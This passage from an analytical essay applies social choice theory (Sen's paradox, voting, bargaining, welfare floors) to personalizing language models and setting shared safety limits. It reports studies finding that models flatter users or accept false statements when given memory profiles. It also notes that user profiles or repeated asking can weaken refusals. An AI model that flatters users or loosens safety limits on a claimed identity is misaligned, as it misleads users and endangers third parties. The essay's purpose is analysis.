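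Cai and colleagues found much smaller gains with PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. After filtering, it had 1,287 users with about six conversations each. A single pooled reward model predicted 64.4% of the users' choices, and none of the existing personalized methods they tested did better. Their method reached 64.9%, or 65.3% when they built it on a newer reward model. On a dataset of summaries with 100 comparisons from each of 20 training users, the pooled model scored 67.8% and their best version 69.6%.

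Part of the difference between the two studies is in the data. Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but they needed many opinions on the same responses, so they had language models simulate the users and supply 50 judgments per prompt. Simulated users with a few fixed traits are probably more consistent than real ones. The study also had real volunteers, but only 28, and the alternative was one default answer.

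More recent studies suggest that the benefit of personalization depends heavily on what the system knows about the user. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's preferences and used them to choose among responses from several models. Choosing by the prompt alone had a predicted win rate of 54% against always using the model with the highest average utility. Choosing by both the prompt and the user's preferences raised it to 65%. Stating those preferences in the best single model's prompt worked about as well, and combining the two methods worked better still. These results are predicted from estimated preferences rather than measured with new votes, but they suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit without training anything for each user.

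In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalized responses no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out only slightly ahead of neutral, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 did worse when they personalized. AI judges gave higher ratings than people did, and even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with people's, so results that depend on AI judges, including the simulated tests above, deserve less weight. Newer models may do better, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that even the strongest model it tested predicted personal preferences with less than 76% accuracy on every subject.

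A description of the user may also give a model too little information. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model a description of a user and had it choose which of two headlines was closer to that user's style. It was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Using this model to pick the best of 30 headlines improved word overlap by 1.3%, compared with 15.5% for a reward model trained on users' data.

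Users with little data or unusual preferences gain least from personalization. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only about 38% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the other methods did worse still. Some of this is chance, because each user had only about three test conversations and the researchers identified the worst-served users by their test results. But giving extra weight during training to users with high errors raised the figure by less than one percentage point. The case for personalization relies heavily on helping people whom pooled models serve badly, and these results give little sign that current methods do so.

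### Costs to the user

A model that knows what its user believes can agree with them more easily. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with stored memories, distinguishes three forms of such agreement. An assistant may accept a false statement that fits the user's profile, confirm a memory that isn't in its records, or endorse an exaggerated version of the user's values. The test includes plausible invented memories to see whether the assistant rejects them.

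*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that some models agreed with users more when given a memory profile. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout didn't, though Llama may have differed because it was bad at building profiles. Models also reflected the user's point of view more when the context contained more information about the user. Still, the paper argues that personalization doesn't have to produce flattery. A model can learn how technical an explanation should be without adopting the user's politics, and in a political discussion it can acknowledge the user's views and still raise others.

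A personalized model may flatter a user because it is responding to that user's beliefs, or because any personal description makes it more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) can distinguish these explanations because it puts the same question to a model with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible. If flattery rises equally with both profiles, removing sensitive beliefs from the user's profile won't fix it.

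Personalization may also reduce accuracy. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, the system that had information about its users chose models with lower average benchmark scores. This could be because benchmarks miss things people reasonably care about, such as tone, or because people prefer some answers that are less correct. Win rates don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for a medical assistant.

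Gârbacea worries that personalization could narrow people's views. She thinks a personalized language model could isolate people more than a recommender system does, because it also summarizes and interprets what they see instead of only selecting it. She would maximize users' satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints. She adds that many users don't want to live in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference like any other. For users who don't have this preference, somebody else has to set the minimum.

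Her other safeguards would let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and would have the system ask when it is unsure of a preference instead of guessing. These would help with errors in a profile, but they wouldn't help a user who enjoys being flattered and doesn't want to correct anything.

It is harder to assess whether personalization weakens refusals. A profile describing the user as a doctor might lead an assistant to give information it would otherwise withhold, and an adapter might have a similar effect by accident, because it modifies the behavior that safety training produced. The usual measures of success wouldn't reveal this. Sui and colleagues scored tags, ratings and word overlap, while Cai and colleagues scored predictions of which response a user would choose. A reward model would score higher on Cai and colleagues' measure if it learned that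 a user dislikes refusals. Gârbacea proposes leaving safety behavior out of personalization altogether, which means some limits have to apply to every user.

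## When people care about what other people's models do

The case for personalization assumes that users care only about their own model. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that when preferences about other people's affairs count too, giving people control over even a small part of their own lives can conflict with the Pareto condition. The paper starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. On this view, if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer them white.

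### A setting for explicit fiction

Suppose Ruth and Leo each have a writing assistant, and the developer can switch on a setting that lets an assistant write explicit fiction. Under option N the setting is on for neither, under R it is on only for Ruth, and under L it is on only for Leo. Ruth dislikes explicit fiction but thinks it would harm Leo more than her, so she ranks the options N, R, L from best to worst. Leo enjoys it but would most like to broaden Ruth's tastes, so he ranks them R, L, N.

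N and R differ only in Ruth's assistant. She prefers N, so if she controls her own assistant, the developer can't choose R. N and L differ only in Leo's assistant. He prefers L, so if he controls his, the developer can't choose N. Both users prefer R to L, so weak Pareto rules out L, and no option is left. As a ranking, N is above R, R is above L, and L is above N, which is a cycle.

Sen's original example, about a prude, a lascivious man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, has the same rankings. He proved that no rule can combine unrestricted domain and weak Pareto with a condition he called minimal liberalism. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each control at least one pair of options, which means that if a person prefers one option in their pair, the group doesn't choose the other while the preferred one is available.

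Ruth's and Leo's pairs both include option N. If two people controlled the same pair, they could disagree about it and rule out both options. If their pairs have no option in common, the cycle has four steps, as in an example by Julian Blau that Suzumura (2007) discusses in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. One person controls the choice between p and q and ranks the options s, p, q, r. The other controls the choice between r and s and ranks them q, r, s, p. Then p beats q by the first person's control, q beats r unanimously, r beats s by the second person's control, and s beats p unanimously.

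Sen's theorem requires only that the group choose something, not that it have a transitive ranking or satisfy pairwise independence. Personalization therefore can't avoid Sen's theorem by giving up the ranking, as it does Arrow's. Giving each user their own model also gives each of them a personal sphere, which is what minimal liberalism requires. So personalization runs into Sen's problem whenever preferences like Ruth's and Leo's count.

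### How much people have to care

Only one person could read Sen's book, but a developer can switch the setting on for both users (option B). Suppose Ruth gains 1 unit of utility if her own setting is off and 2 if Leo's is off, while Leo gains 1 if his own is on and 2 if Ruth's is on.

| Option | Ruth | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| N, neither has the setting | 3 | 0 |
| R, only Ruth has it | 2 | 2 |
| L, only Leo has it | 1 | 1 |
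| B, both have it | 0 | 3 |

Ruth is better off by 1 if she turns her setting off, and Leo is better off by 1 if he turns his on, whatever the other does. They end up with L, although both prefer R. As Suzumura notes, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both.

Ruth and Leo both care twice as much about the other's assistant as about their own. If the weights were reversed, both would prefer L to R and there would be no conflict. If only one of them cared more about the other's assistant, they would disagree about R and L, so the Pareto condition wouldn't apply. Mild disapproval of other people's settings therefore isn't enough to cause the conflict in this example. Few users will care more about a stranger's preferred paragraph length than about their own, but some may care more about a stranger's settings on sex, religion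 or politics.

*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) makes the related argument that if the people who write a constitution choose the right actions to protect, conflicts between rights and the Pareto condition will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur. A developer could similarly give users control over settings that matter much more to them than to anyone else. That would easily cover tone and length, but it wouldn't settle what to do about explicit fiction.

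### Discounting preferences about other people

The simplest reply is to ignore Ruth's opinion of Leo's assistant and Leo's opinion of hers. Each then gets the setting they want for themselves, which is option L.

Sen's own proposal is less drastic. In Suzumura's version, a "liberal" person asks society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with everyone's choices within their own spheres. Ruth's control puts N above R, and Leo's puts L above N, so together they imply that L is above R. If Ruth is liberal, she still prefers R to L but doesn't ask for that preference to count. The Pareto condition requires everyone's agreement, so one liberal person is enough to stop it from ruling out L, and the developer can choose L. The result here is the same whether Ruth or Leo is liberal, but in Blau's example the choice can be p or r, depending on who is liberal and how they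 fill in the rest of the ranking.

This solution partly gives up the Pareto condition, since the developer chooses L although both users would rather have R. Sen accepted this, concluding that whether unanimity should settle a question depends on people's reasons for agreeing. Giving up the condition altogether would be a much bigger problem for personalization, because the argument for giving all users their favorite models depends on it. But the argument only needs the condition to apply to users' preferences about their own models, and a developer can keep that part of it.

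The developer would still have to decide which preferences count as meddling. If Leo's assistant writes explicit stories about Ruth, her objection concerns his assistant, but it isn't meddling in any ordinary sense. If the characters are invented, her objection is closer to mere disapproval. A story about a thinly disguised Ruth is somewhere in between. Knowing whose assistant wrote the story won't settle these cases, so the developer needs a view about which effects of one person's model on someone else give that person a legitimate complaint.

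Ruth may also describe a story as being about her, while Leo describes it as being about a character. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition when people's perspectives differ in this way. Some theorists had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften the paradox.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody else has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this account also leads to a version of Sen's paradox, and that assuming away the preferences that cause the paradox is harder to justify on this account. Pettit wants people's freedom to be secure whatever others happen to want, so it would be odd to secure it by assuming that others don't have those preferences.

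### Letting the worst-off person decide

Interpersonal comparisons can get around Arrow's theorem, and Suzumura proved that they can also get around Sen's. Under his rule, a person who controls the choice between two options can insist on the one they prefer only if it improves the position of whoever is worst off.

Suppose the utilities in the table measure welfare on a common scale. If Ruth insisted on N instead of R, the lowest utility would fall from 2 to 0, so she no longer gets to decide between those two. Leo can still insist on L instead of N, because that raises the lowest utility from 0 to 1. Ruth can likewise insist on L instead of B. Both prefer R to L, so only R is left.

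The rule works, but it gives Ruth an assistant that writes explicit fiction because Leo would be unhappy otherwise. His low utility under N comes partly from wanting to control her choices. The developer could leave such wishes out of its measure of welfare, but then it would be discounting meddlesome preferences again, which already resolves the conflict without the rule.

### Trading control

Ruth and Leo could also agree that she will turn her setting on and he will turn his off. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a retelling of Sen's story in which the two men agree that only the prude will read the book. If people may trade their rights, such a deal does not seem illiberal.

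Their deal is also a bargaining problem with a natural disagreement point. Without a deal, each controls their own assistant and they end up with L, which is worth 1 to each. R would give each of them 1 more. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select R, even if Ruth and Leo can use lotteries. The developer still has to decide what each person controls at the start, but it doesn't have to invent a fallback as it would if everyone shared a model.

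That starting point can reward bad behavior. Someone with no interest in explicit fiction could turn the setting on just to get a concession from Ruth for turning it off. Large numbers of objectors are also a problem. If a million people object to Leo's setting, each would prefer that someone else compensate him.

Gibbard proposed building waivers into the rule. A person loses a right when using it would prompt responses that leave that person no better off. Ruth would like to replace R with N, but Leo would then replace N with L, which is worse for her than R. Leo would like to replace R with B, but Ruth would then replace B with L. Both therefore waive their rights, and R remains the outcome. Gibbard proved that this rule is always compatible with the Pareto condition.

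Suzumura objects to the result in a similar example about bedroom walls, where both people end up with the color they dislike. Here, Ruth gets explicit fiction and Leo doesn't. This outcome is easier to accept if they agreed to it than if the developer inferred from their preferences that they would.

Exactly when people waive a right also matters. Jerry Kelly suggested that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them strictly worse off. Suzumura proved that with this waiver, no rule can respect the remaining rights in every profile, even if the rule is allowed to violate the Pareto condition.

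### Would the deal last?

Once they have agreed on R, Ruth can raise her utility from 2 to 3 by secretly turning her setting off. Leo can do the same by turning his on. If both cheat, they are back at L.

Enforcing a deal about a book would mean watching what people read at home. A developer can enforce a deal about settings much more easily, by locking them. But the developer would have to keep a record of a private bargain and hold Ruth to it if she changed her mind. A liberal might reasonably let her make the deal but refuse to enforce it.

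The deal might also last without enforcement. Suzumura considers what happens if each person can predict how the other will respond. Ruth could keep her setting on only as long as Leo keeps his off. If Leo knows this, he has no reason to cheat, because Ruth would turn hers off and he would end up with L. Under Suzumura's definition of stability, R and L are both stable, and R is the efficient one. Software could link the two settings so that neither user has to monitor the other. This might suit two people who know each other, but it is hard to imagine it working for users who have never met.

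### When rights conflict with each other

Gibbard also found a conflict that doesn't involve the Pareto condition. Suppose Ruth and Leo both write newsletters, and each can set their assistant to a plain or an ornate style. Leo wants their styles to match, and Ruth wants them to differ. If the styles match, Ruth would rather change hers, so her control over her own assistant rules out both matching combinations. If they differ, Leo would rather change his, so his control rules out the other two, and no combination is left.

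Sen's condition avoids this because it can give each person control over only one pair of options. But it would be odd to let Leo choose his style when Ruth's is plain and not when hers is ornate. Gibbard instead proposed protecting only unconditional preferences. Neither user prefers one style regardless of what the other does, so neither can rule anything out. Rights restricted in this way never conflict with one another, but they can still conflict with the Pareto condition because, whatever the other does, Ruth wants her explicit-fiction setting off and Leo wants his on.

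### Rights as permitted moves

Many critics think the mistake is to define a right as a power over outcomes. Ruth has the right to choose her assistant's style, but not to have it differ from Leo's. If both freely choose the plain style, she may be disappointed, but nobody has violated her rights.

Suzumura traces this idea to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik developed it using game forms. A game form lists the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences. A right is then the freedom to choose any permitted move, together with other people's duty not to make forbidden ones.

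Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura use an example of two people choosing shirts to show how far this can differ from Sen's definition. In the newsletter version, Ruth and Leo each choose a style without knowing what the other will choose. Each might cautiously pick the style whose worst result is less bad for them. They may well end up with a combination that one of them would like to change. Under Sen's definition, this can violate that person's right, even though both chose freely.

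Game forms describe personalization well, because a developer usually offers each user a menu of settings without comparing all the possible combinations. Gibbard's conflict disappears, because every combination of permitted moves has some outcome. Sen's conflict remains, because Ruth and Leo still end up with L even though they both prefer R. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expected the conflict with the Pareto condition to persist "under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

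Yoshihara (2005) is more optimistic in a survey of later work. Some game forms satisfy plausible liberal standards and also have efficient Nash equilibria, where no player gains by changing only their own move. With only an on–off switch for each assistant, L is the only equilibrium, so Ruth and Leo would need extra moves, such as signing a binding agreement or linking their settings.

A list of permitted moves also leaves out people's motives. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that an employer may fire a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Similarly, a developer may close an account because the user hasn't paid, but arguably not because it dislikes the political views the user expressed in private. Closing the account is the same move in both cases, so whether it violates the user's rights depends on the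 developer's reason.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura deliberately set aside how a society decides which moves to permit, but that decision is most of a developer's problem. Treating Leo's right as a permitted move doesn't tell the developer whether to let him generate explicit stories about Ruth.

### Does the paradox apply to training on human feedback?

Under Sen's theorem, no rule can protect two people's spheres and satisfy the Pareto condition in every profile. Many profiles create no conflict, so the theorem doesn't imply Mishra's conclusion that a model trained democratically on human feedback can respect the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator. Mishra's example about a political party, described earlier, is one such profile. It would produce Sen's cycle only if annotator B ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last.

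A more basic problem with the example is that a shared model gives every user the same answer about a political party, so that answer isn't any one annotator's private business. Sen's condition protects choices between options that differ only in one person's own affairs, and with a single model for everyone, there may be no such options.

Mishra's other example is more promising because what appears on one student's screen can be a private matter. In this example, a student might not want a classroom assistant to use language they consider racist. But a separate filter for each student would solve this problem, unless students or their parents also care about other students' filters. Sen's paradox is therefore a bigger threat to the separate models Mishra recommends than to the single model Mishra criticizes.

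## Shared safety limits and other decisions that stay collective

Giving Leo control over his own assistant doesn't settle whether it may write explicit stories about Ruth. Somebody has to decide what his control covers, and that decision binds Ruth too. Decisions like this stay collective however well developers personalize their models. A decision is collective if at least one of the following is true:

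- One person's setting has an external effect, which is an effect on someone other than that model's user.
- Only one setting can exist.
- The decision says what counts as personal.

Developers often respond to such decisions with a shared limit, a restriction on model behavior that applies to every user whatever that user prefers.

### Applying the test

A developer could easily give different users different limits on help with weapons or cyberattacks, but an attack harms people who never chose the attacker's setting. Suppose a million users each choose a limit between 0 (the model helps with anything) and 10 (it refuses the whole subject), and all but one choose 9. An attacker needs only one permissive model, so everyone's safety depends on the lowest limit anyone chose, not on the average. Letting each user set their own safety limit is therefore not neutral, because the most permissive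 user decides for everyone.

A shared limit can allow for different circumstances. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, discuss a security expert who asks a model for code to analyze a vulnerability. Refusing makes the model useless to the expert, but complying may help a criminal who claims to be one. A good assistant might therefore first ask whether the user has authorization. The rule about what counts as authorization would still be the same for everyone.

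Factual standards are harder to classify. Someone who wants their horoscope presented as fact affects nobody else if they keep it to themselves, but a doctor who wants agreeable answers about drug doses endangers patients. Some effects are tiny for one user but add up to large ones across millions. Gârbacea argues that public debate requires some common information, which may erode if everyone's assistant selects and interprets the news differently.

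The base model is a collective choice because all users' adapters modify the same one. Defaults are also collective, since the model has to behave somehow towards new users before it knows what they want, and someone else must choose that behavior. If the developer takes the defaults from a pooled reward model, the Borda count determines them, and users who never open the settings keep them. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and its critics complain that the results are bland.

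How to divide computing power is a collective decision as long as it is scarce, because nobody else can use an hour that a clinic gives to one user's assistant. Where to draw the boundary between personal and shared decisions is a collective decision even when computing power is plentiful, because Ruth and Leo can't each draw it their own way.

### Gârbacea's three categories

Gârbacea calls her own proposal "bounded personalization". She sorts model behavior into three categories:

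- Clearly appropriate to personalize: style, tone, length, format, technical level and language register.
- Requires safeguards: value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users and emotionally charged situations.
- Must remain universal: factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation and content that harms third parties.

She mainly asks whether a behavior has external effects, so her categories mostly agree with the test. They differ on content that could harm users themselves, which her explanation of the universal category includes even though such harm isn't an external effect. There may be good reasons to override users' choices for their own protection, for example when they are children or in a crisis, but the choices are still theirs.

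Behavior that requires safeguards is partly personal and partly collective. For example, users may choose how an assistant discusses religion, but only under conditions that others set, such as a rule against reinforcing harmful patterns. Gârbacea's categories cover only behavior, not who gets scarce computing power.

She considers the objection that nobody could audit or regulate billions of models that all behave differently. She replies that today's shared models already behave inconsistently, and that universal limits would preserve accountability. A universal limit gives auditors something definite to check, but they would have to test it with many user profiles, since a profile may weaken it.

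Gârbacea suggests setting the boundaries through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. But legislatures also vote when deliberation doesn't produce agreement, and she doesn't say which voting rule developers should use.

### Boundaries set by a company, and limits across companies

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build applications direct the models within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

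This is close to bounded personalization. The update retired much of the detailed guidance on style, which makes sense because style rarely affects anyone but the user. It also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what its user wants, while firm safety boundaries apply regardless.

Since OpenAI sets the boundaries itself, a voting cycle among its users can't stop it from choosing. A dictator avoids cycles in Arrow's theorem for the same reason. But the company still has to weigh conflicting wishes, and dividing up the roles doesn't give it a method for doing so. Written constitutions for AI have the same problem because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody still has to decide what happens when the principles conflict.

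One company's limits also don't bind its competitors, so an attacker can use the most permissive model on the market. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

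The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls this limit a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that rises whenever a laboratory demonstrates its safeguards is more a condition for proceeding than a fixed maximum. Whether it ever stops anyone depends on who judges the safeguards.

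The essay also praises competition for giving people choice. Choice among laboratories has the same advantage as personalization and the same weakness, which is that it doesn't protect people from a model someone else chose.

### One scale of strictness

Suppose three groups of equal size must share one limit on help with cyberattacks, on the scale from 0 to 10. Students of computer security want 2, software companies want 5, and hospitals, which fear attacks, want 9. Each group likes limits less the further they are from its favorite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

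The median, 5, then wins every pairwise vote. Companies and hospitals prefer it to any lower limit, and companies and students prefer it to any higher one. By Black's theorem, majority voting also ranks the remaining limits without a cycle.

Groups have no reason to lie about their favorites under this rule. If hospitals claim to want 10, the median is still 5, and if they claim to want 4, it moves to 4, which is worse for them. Taking the average would reward exaggeration, since claiming 10 would raise the result from 5.33 to 5.67.

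The median avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up unrestricted domain, and preferences about safety may not be single-peaked. Hospitals might think a halfway limit is the worst, because it hampers the people who test their defenses while determined criminals get around it. If hospitals rank the three limits 9, 2, 5, companies 5, 9, 2, and students 2, 5, 9, the groups' majority preferences form the same cycle as those of the three users of the medical assistant.

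### Packages of limits

A shared measure such as perplexity would at least let the laboratories express their disagreement about capability on one scale. But they would also have to agree on safeguards, and majority voting on both together can cycle even when each part is simple.

Suppose a developer strictly limits help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and could relax any of these limits. Relaxing a limit gives researchers in that field a benefit of 3 and each of the other two groups a harm of 1 from added risk. The table shows four of the eight possible packages.

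| Limits relaxed | Security researchers | Biologists | Chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Cyberattacks and biology | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Biologists and chemists would rather relax no limits than relax only the one on cyberattacks. Security researchers and chemists prefer relaxing only the cyberattack limit to relaxing the biology limit as well. Security researchers and biologists prefer relaxing the cyberattack and biology limits to relaxing all three. But all three groups prefer relaxing everything to relaxing nothing, which completes the cycle. Each of the other four packages also loses a majority vote to some other package, so none of the eight is unbeaten.

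The developer could instead hold a separate vote on each limit. Two of the three groups vote to keep each one, so all three limits stay, even though every group would be better off if all three were relaxed. Voting issue by issue therefore violates weak Pareto.

That may be for the best here. All three groups are specialists who gain from access in their own field, and their agreement leaves out everyone else who would bear the risk. If the public counts as a fourth group and loses 1 for each limit relaxed, relaxing all three no longer makes every group better off.

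### What each method gives up

Suppose now that students and companies each lose 1 unit of welfare for every step the limit on cyberattacks moves away from the one they favor, and hospitals lose 3. The methods for setting the limit then give very different results.

| Method | Limit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median vote | 5 | Unrestricted domain |
| Issue-by-issue votes | 5 | Weak Pareto, if there are several limits |
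| Veto for the most cautious | 9 | The wishes of everyone less cautious |
| Bargaining, with no limit until all agree | 2.67 | Pairwise independence |
| Bargaining, with no access until all agree | 8.67 | Pairwise independence |
| Highest total welfare | 9 | Arrow's refusal to compare people's welfare |
| Highest total welfare, if nobody may lose more than 6 | 8 | The same, and some total welfare |

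The two kinds of voting ignore how much more hospitals have at stake.

With a veto, the limit can fall from 10 only as far as everyone accepts, and hospitals block anything below 9. This is the reverse of letting users choose for themselves, where the most permissive person sets the limit. With millions of users, somebody will want 10, just as somebody would always veto releasing a model. A veto is easier to defend if only people who face serious and irreversible harm have one, but then someone has to decide who those people are.

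The bargaining results depend almost entirely on the fallback, which is what happens until everyone agrees. If the fallback is no limit, students are already close to what they want. Compared with no limit, a limit of x between 2 and 4 gains students 4 − x, companies x and hospitals 3x. The product of these gains is highest at x = 8/3, or about 2.67. If the fallback is that nobody gets any help, hospitals are the ones who can wait, and the result is 8.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same two answers. Each step matters three times as much to hospitals, but this doesn't affect either solution because it only changes the unit of their utility.

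Maximizing total welfare does take it into account. At a limit of 9, students lose 7 and companies lose 4, for a total of 11, compared with 15 at the median. A floor on welfare caps what anyone can lose. If nobody may lose more than 6, the limit can't go above 8, where students lose 6 and the other groups lose 3 each, raising the total loss to 12.

Floors can also conflict. If nobody may lose more than 5, students need a limit of at most 7 and hospitals need one of at least 7.33, so no limit satisfies both. Someone would then have to raise the cap on losses or decide which group to protect.

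### The impact-space method

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applies welfare floors to model training. It assumes that each person's utility is linear in a response's measured features, such as frankness and caution. If φ lists the response's features and θₙ lists how much person n cares about each one, then person n's utility is φ·θₙ, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

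For each request, the model chooses between two responses. Let α be the difference between their features and p the probability that the model chooses the first one. The model's impact is

ψ = the average of α(p − ½) over all requests.

Person n's welfare is then θₙ·ψ, which measures how much better off they are than if the model chose every response by tossing a coin.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, each request contributes between −½α and +½α. Together these contributions form a convex set of possible impacts, called the impact space, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. The paper proves that every impact inside this set corresponds to exactly one version of the model, apart from differences that don't affect these requests. A developer can therefore choose how the model should affect people's welfare, then calculate which version does that.

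Welfare is linear in ψ, so maximizing total welfare means going as far as possible in one direction within a convex set, which a computer can do easily. A floor such as θₙ·ψ ≥ 0 for every n removes part of the set but leaves it convex.

Suppose two programmers and a hospital manager share a model that receives security questions and medical questions equally often. Compared with tossing a coin between frank and guarded answers, always answering security questions frankly is worth 2 to each programmer and −2 to the manager, while always answering medical questions frankly is worth 1 to each of the three. Under every rule in the table, the model answers all medical questions frankly.

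| Rule | Frank security answers | Each programmer | Manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 100% | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Highest total, with nobody below 0 | 75% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random dictatorship | 67% | 1.67 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Ban on frank security answers | 0% | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The paper proves that a floor works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here the manager's weight rises from 1 to 2. Frank security answers are then worth 4 to the programmers and −4 to the manager, so every mixture of frank and guarded answers has the same weighted total, and the floor sets the mixture at 75%. The added weight also equals the drop in the unweighted total for each unit of welfare the manager gains, so here raising the manager's welfare by 1 lowers that total by 1.

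The paper suggests floors other than zero, such as what each person would get from a random dictatorship, or the highest minimum that everyone can have at once. It also describes a "public spirit" rule that requires people to accept a personal loss if it produces a large enough gain for society.

### Choosing a person at random

In the impact-space version of random dictatorship, the developer draws a new person for each request, and the model answers as that person would want. As before, nobody gains by lying, and the same is true of issue-by-issue votes in this framework. The paper shows that one ordinary model can match the lottery's average welfare, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to store a separate model for each person.

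The paper calls both methods "unanimous", meaning only that they choose the best outcome when everyone has identical preferences. This condition is weaker than weak Pareto, as the researchers' three separate votes showed.

A random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. If frank security answers were worth only 0.5 to each programmer, guarded ones would give the highest total welfare, but the lottery would still choose frank answers two-thirds of the time. The paper proves that a random dictatorship cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total. It does worst when most people have a weak preference and a small group has a very strong opposing one, as is the case with many safety limits.

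Standard training on pooled comparisons is closely related to random dictatorship. Suppose annotators always pick the response they prefer, each contributes the same share of the labels for every request, and the model chooses responses with the reward model's probabilities. Everyone's average welfare is then the same as under a random dictatorship. If annotators instead choose partly at random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they can gain influence by acting as if they felt more strongly than they do.

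### Why a floor isn't a safety limit

The floor in the table protects the manager only on average. Under it, the model still gives frank answers to 75% of security questions, because the manager's gain from medical answers makes up for the loss. This kind of compensation is reasonable for ordinary disagreements but not for serious harm, since good medical advice doesn't make up for an attack that shuts down a hospital.

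Bao and colleagues similarly object to adding up separate goals in one score, because a high value for one goal can hide a severe violation of another. They would first apply hard limits on safety, legality and privacy. If important information is missing, the model should then ask for it, decline to answer or refer the case to someone else. Only the disagreements that remain would be handled by presenting several positions, personalizing the answer or letting the people affected decide together.

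In the example, a hard limit that bans frank security answers reduces the total from 5 to 1 and leaves both programmers below the floor. The ban is worth that loss if frank answers would enable serious attacks, but not if they would mostly help programmers fix bugs.

Random compromises also work poorly for dangerous requests, because people can ask again. If a model answers one such request in ten and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting an answer. The coin-toss baseline works just as poorly, because a welfare of 0 means being as well off as with a model that helps attackers half the time. Few people would accept that as their guaranteed minimum.

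Models also have to recognize when a limit applies. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 test prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. By their standard, only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. Some responses looked cautious but failed because the model never asked whether the user had authorization.

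### Results on real preferences

The impact-space paper tests its methods on four sets of human choices: between patients for a kidney, recipients for donated food, victims in trolley problems, and responses from language models. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, whose preferences the researchers described with 15 features.

With these annotators, maximizing total welfare, standard RLHF and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the drop came from accommodating a few people who would otherwise have been below the floor. Leaving out any one of them would have made everyone else better off, so a developer who cares about average welfare has a reason to exclude the people the floors are meant to protect.

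Floors also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the hospital manager claimed to lose 3 from frank security answers instead of 2, the floor would reduce their share from 75% to 67%, and the manager's true welfare would rise from 0 to 0.33.

The loss from random dictatorship depended on how much people agreed. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, so a margin of 0.66 means an average split of 83% to 17%.

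| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses are large but far below the theoretical worst case. People mostly agreed on which features of kidney patients and food recipients were good, but differed on how much each feature mattered. Annotators of language models more often wanted opposite things.

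The results depend on how well a linear formula describes each person. It correctly predicted 74.5% of people's remaining choices between language model responses, but only 60.1% in trolley problems, where guessing would get about 50%. More flexible formulas predicted clearly better only for kidney patients, and treating utilities as linear never reduced welfare by more than 4%, as measured by the flexible formula. This is more reassuring about total welfare than about any one person who relies on a floor, because the floor protects the preferences that the formula attributes to that person, which may be wrong.

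### Public input into the rules

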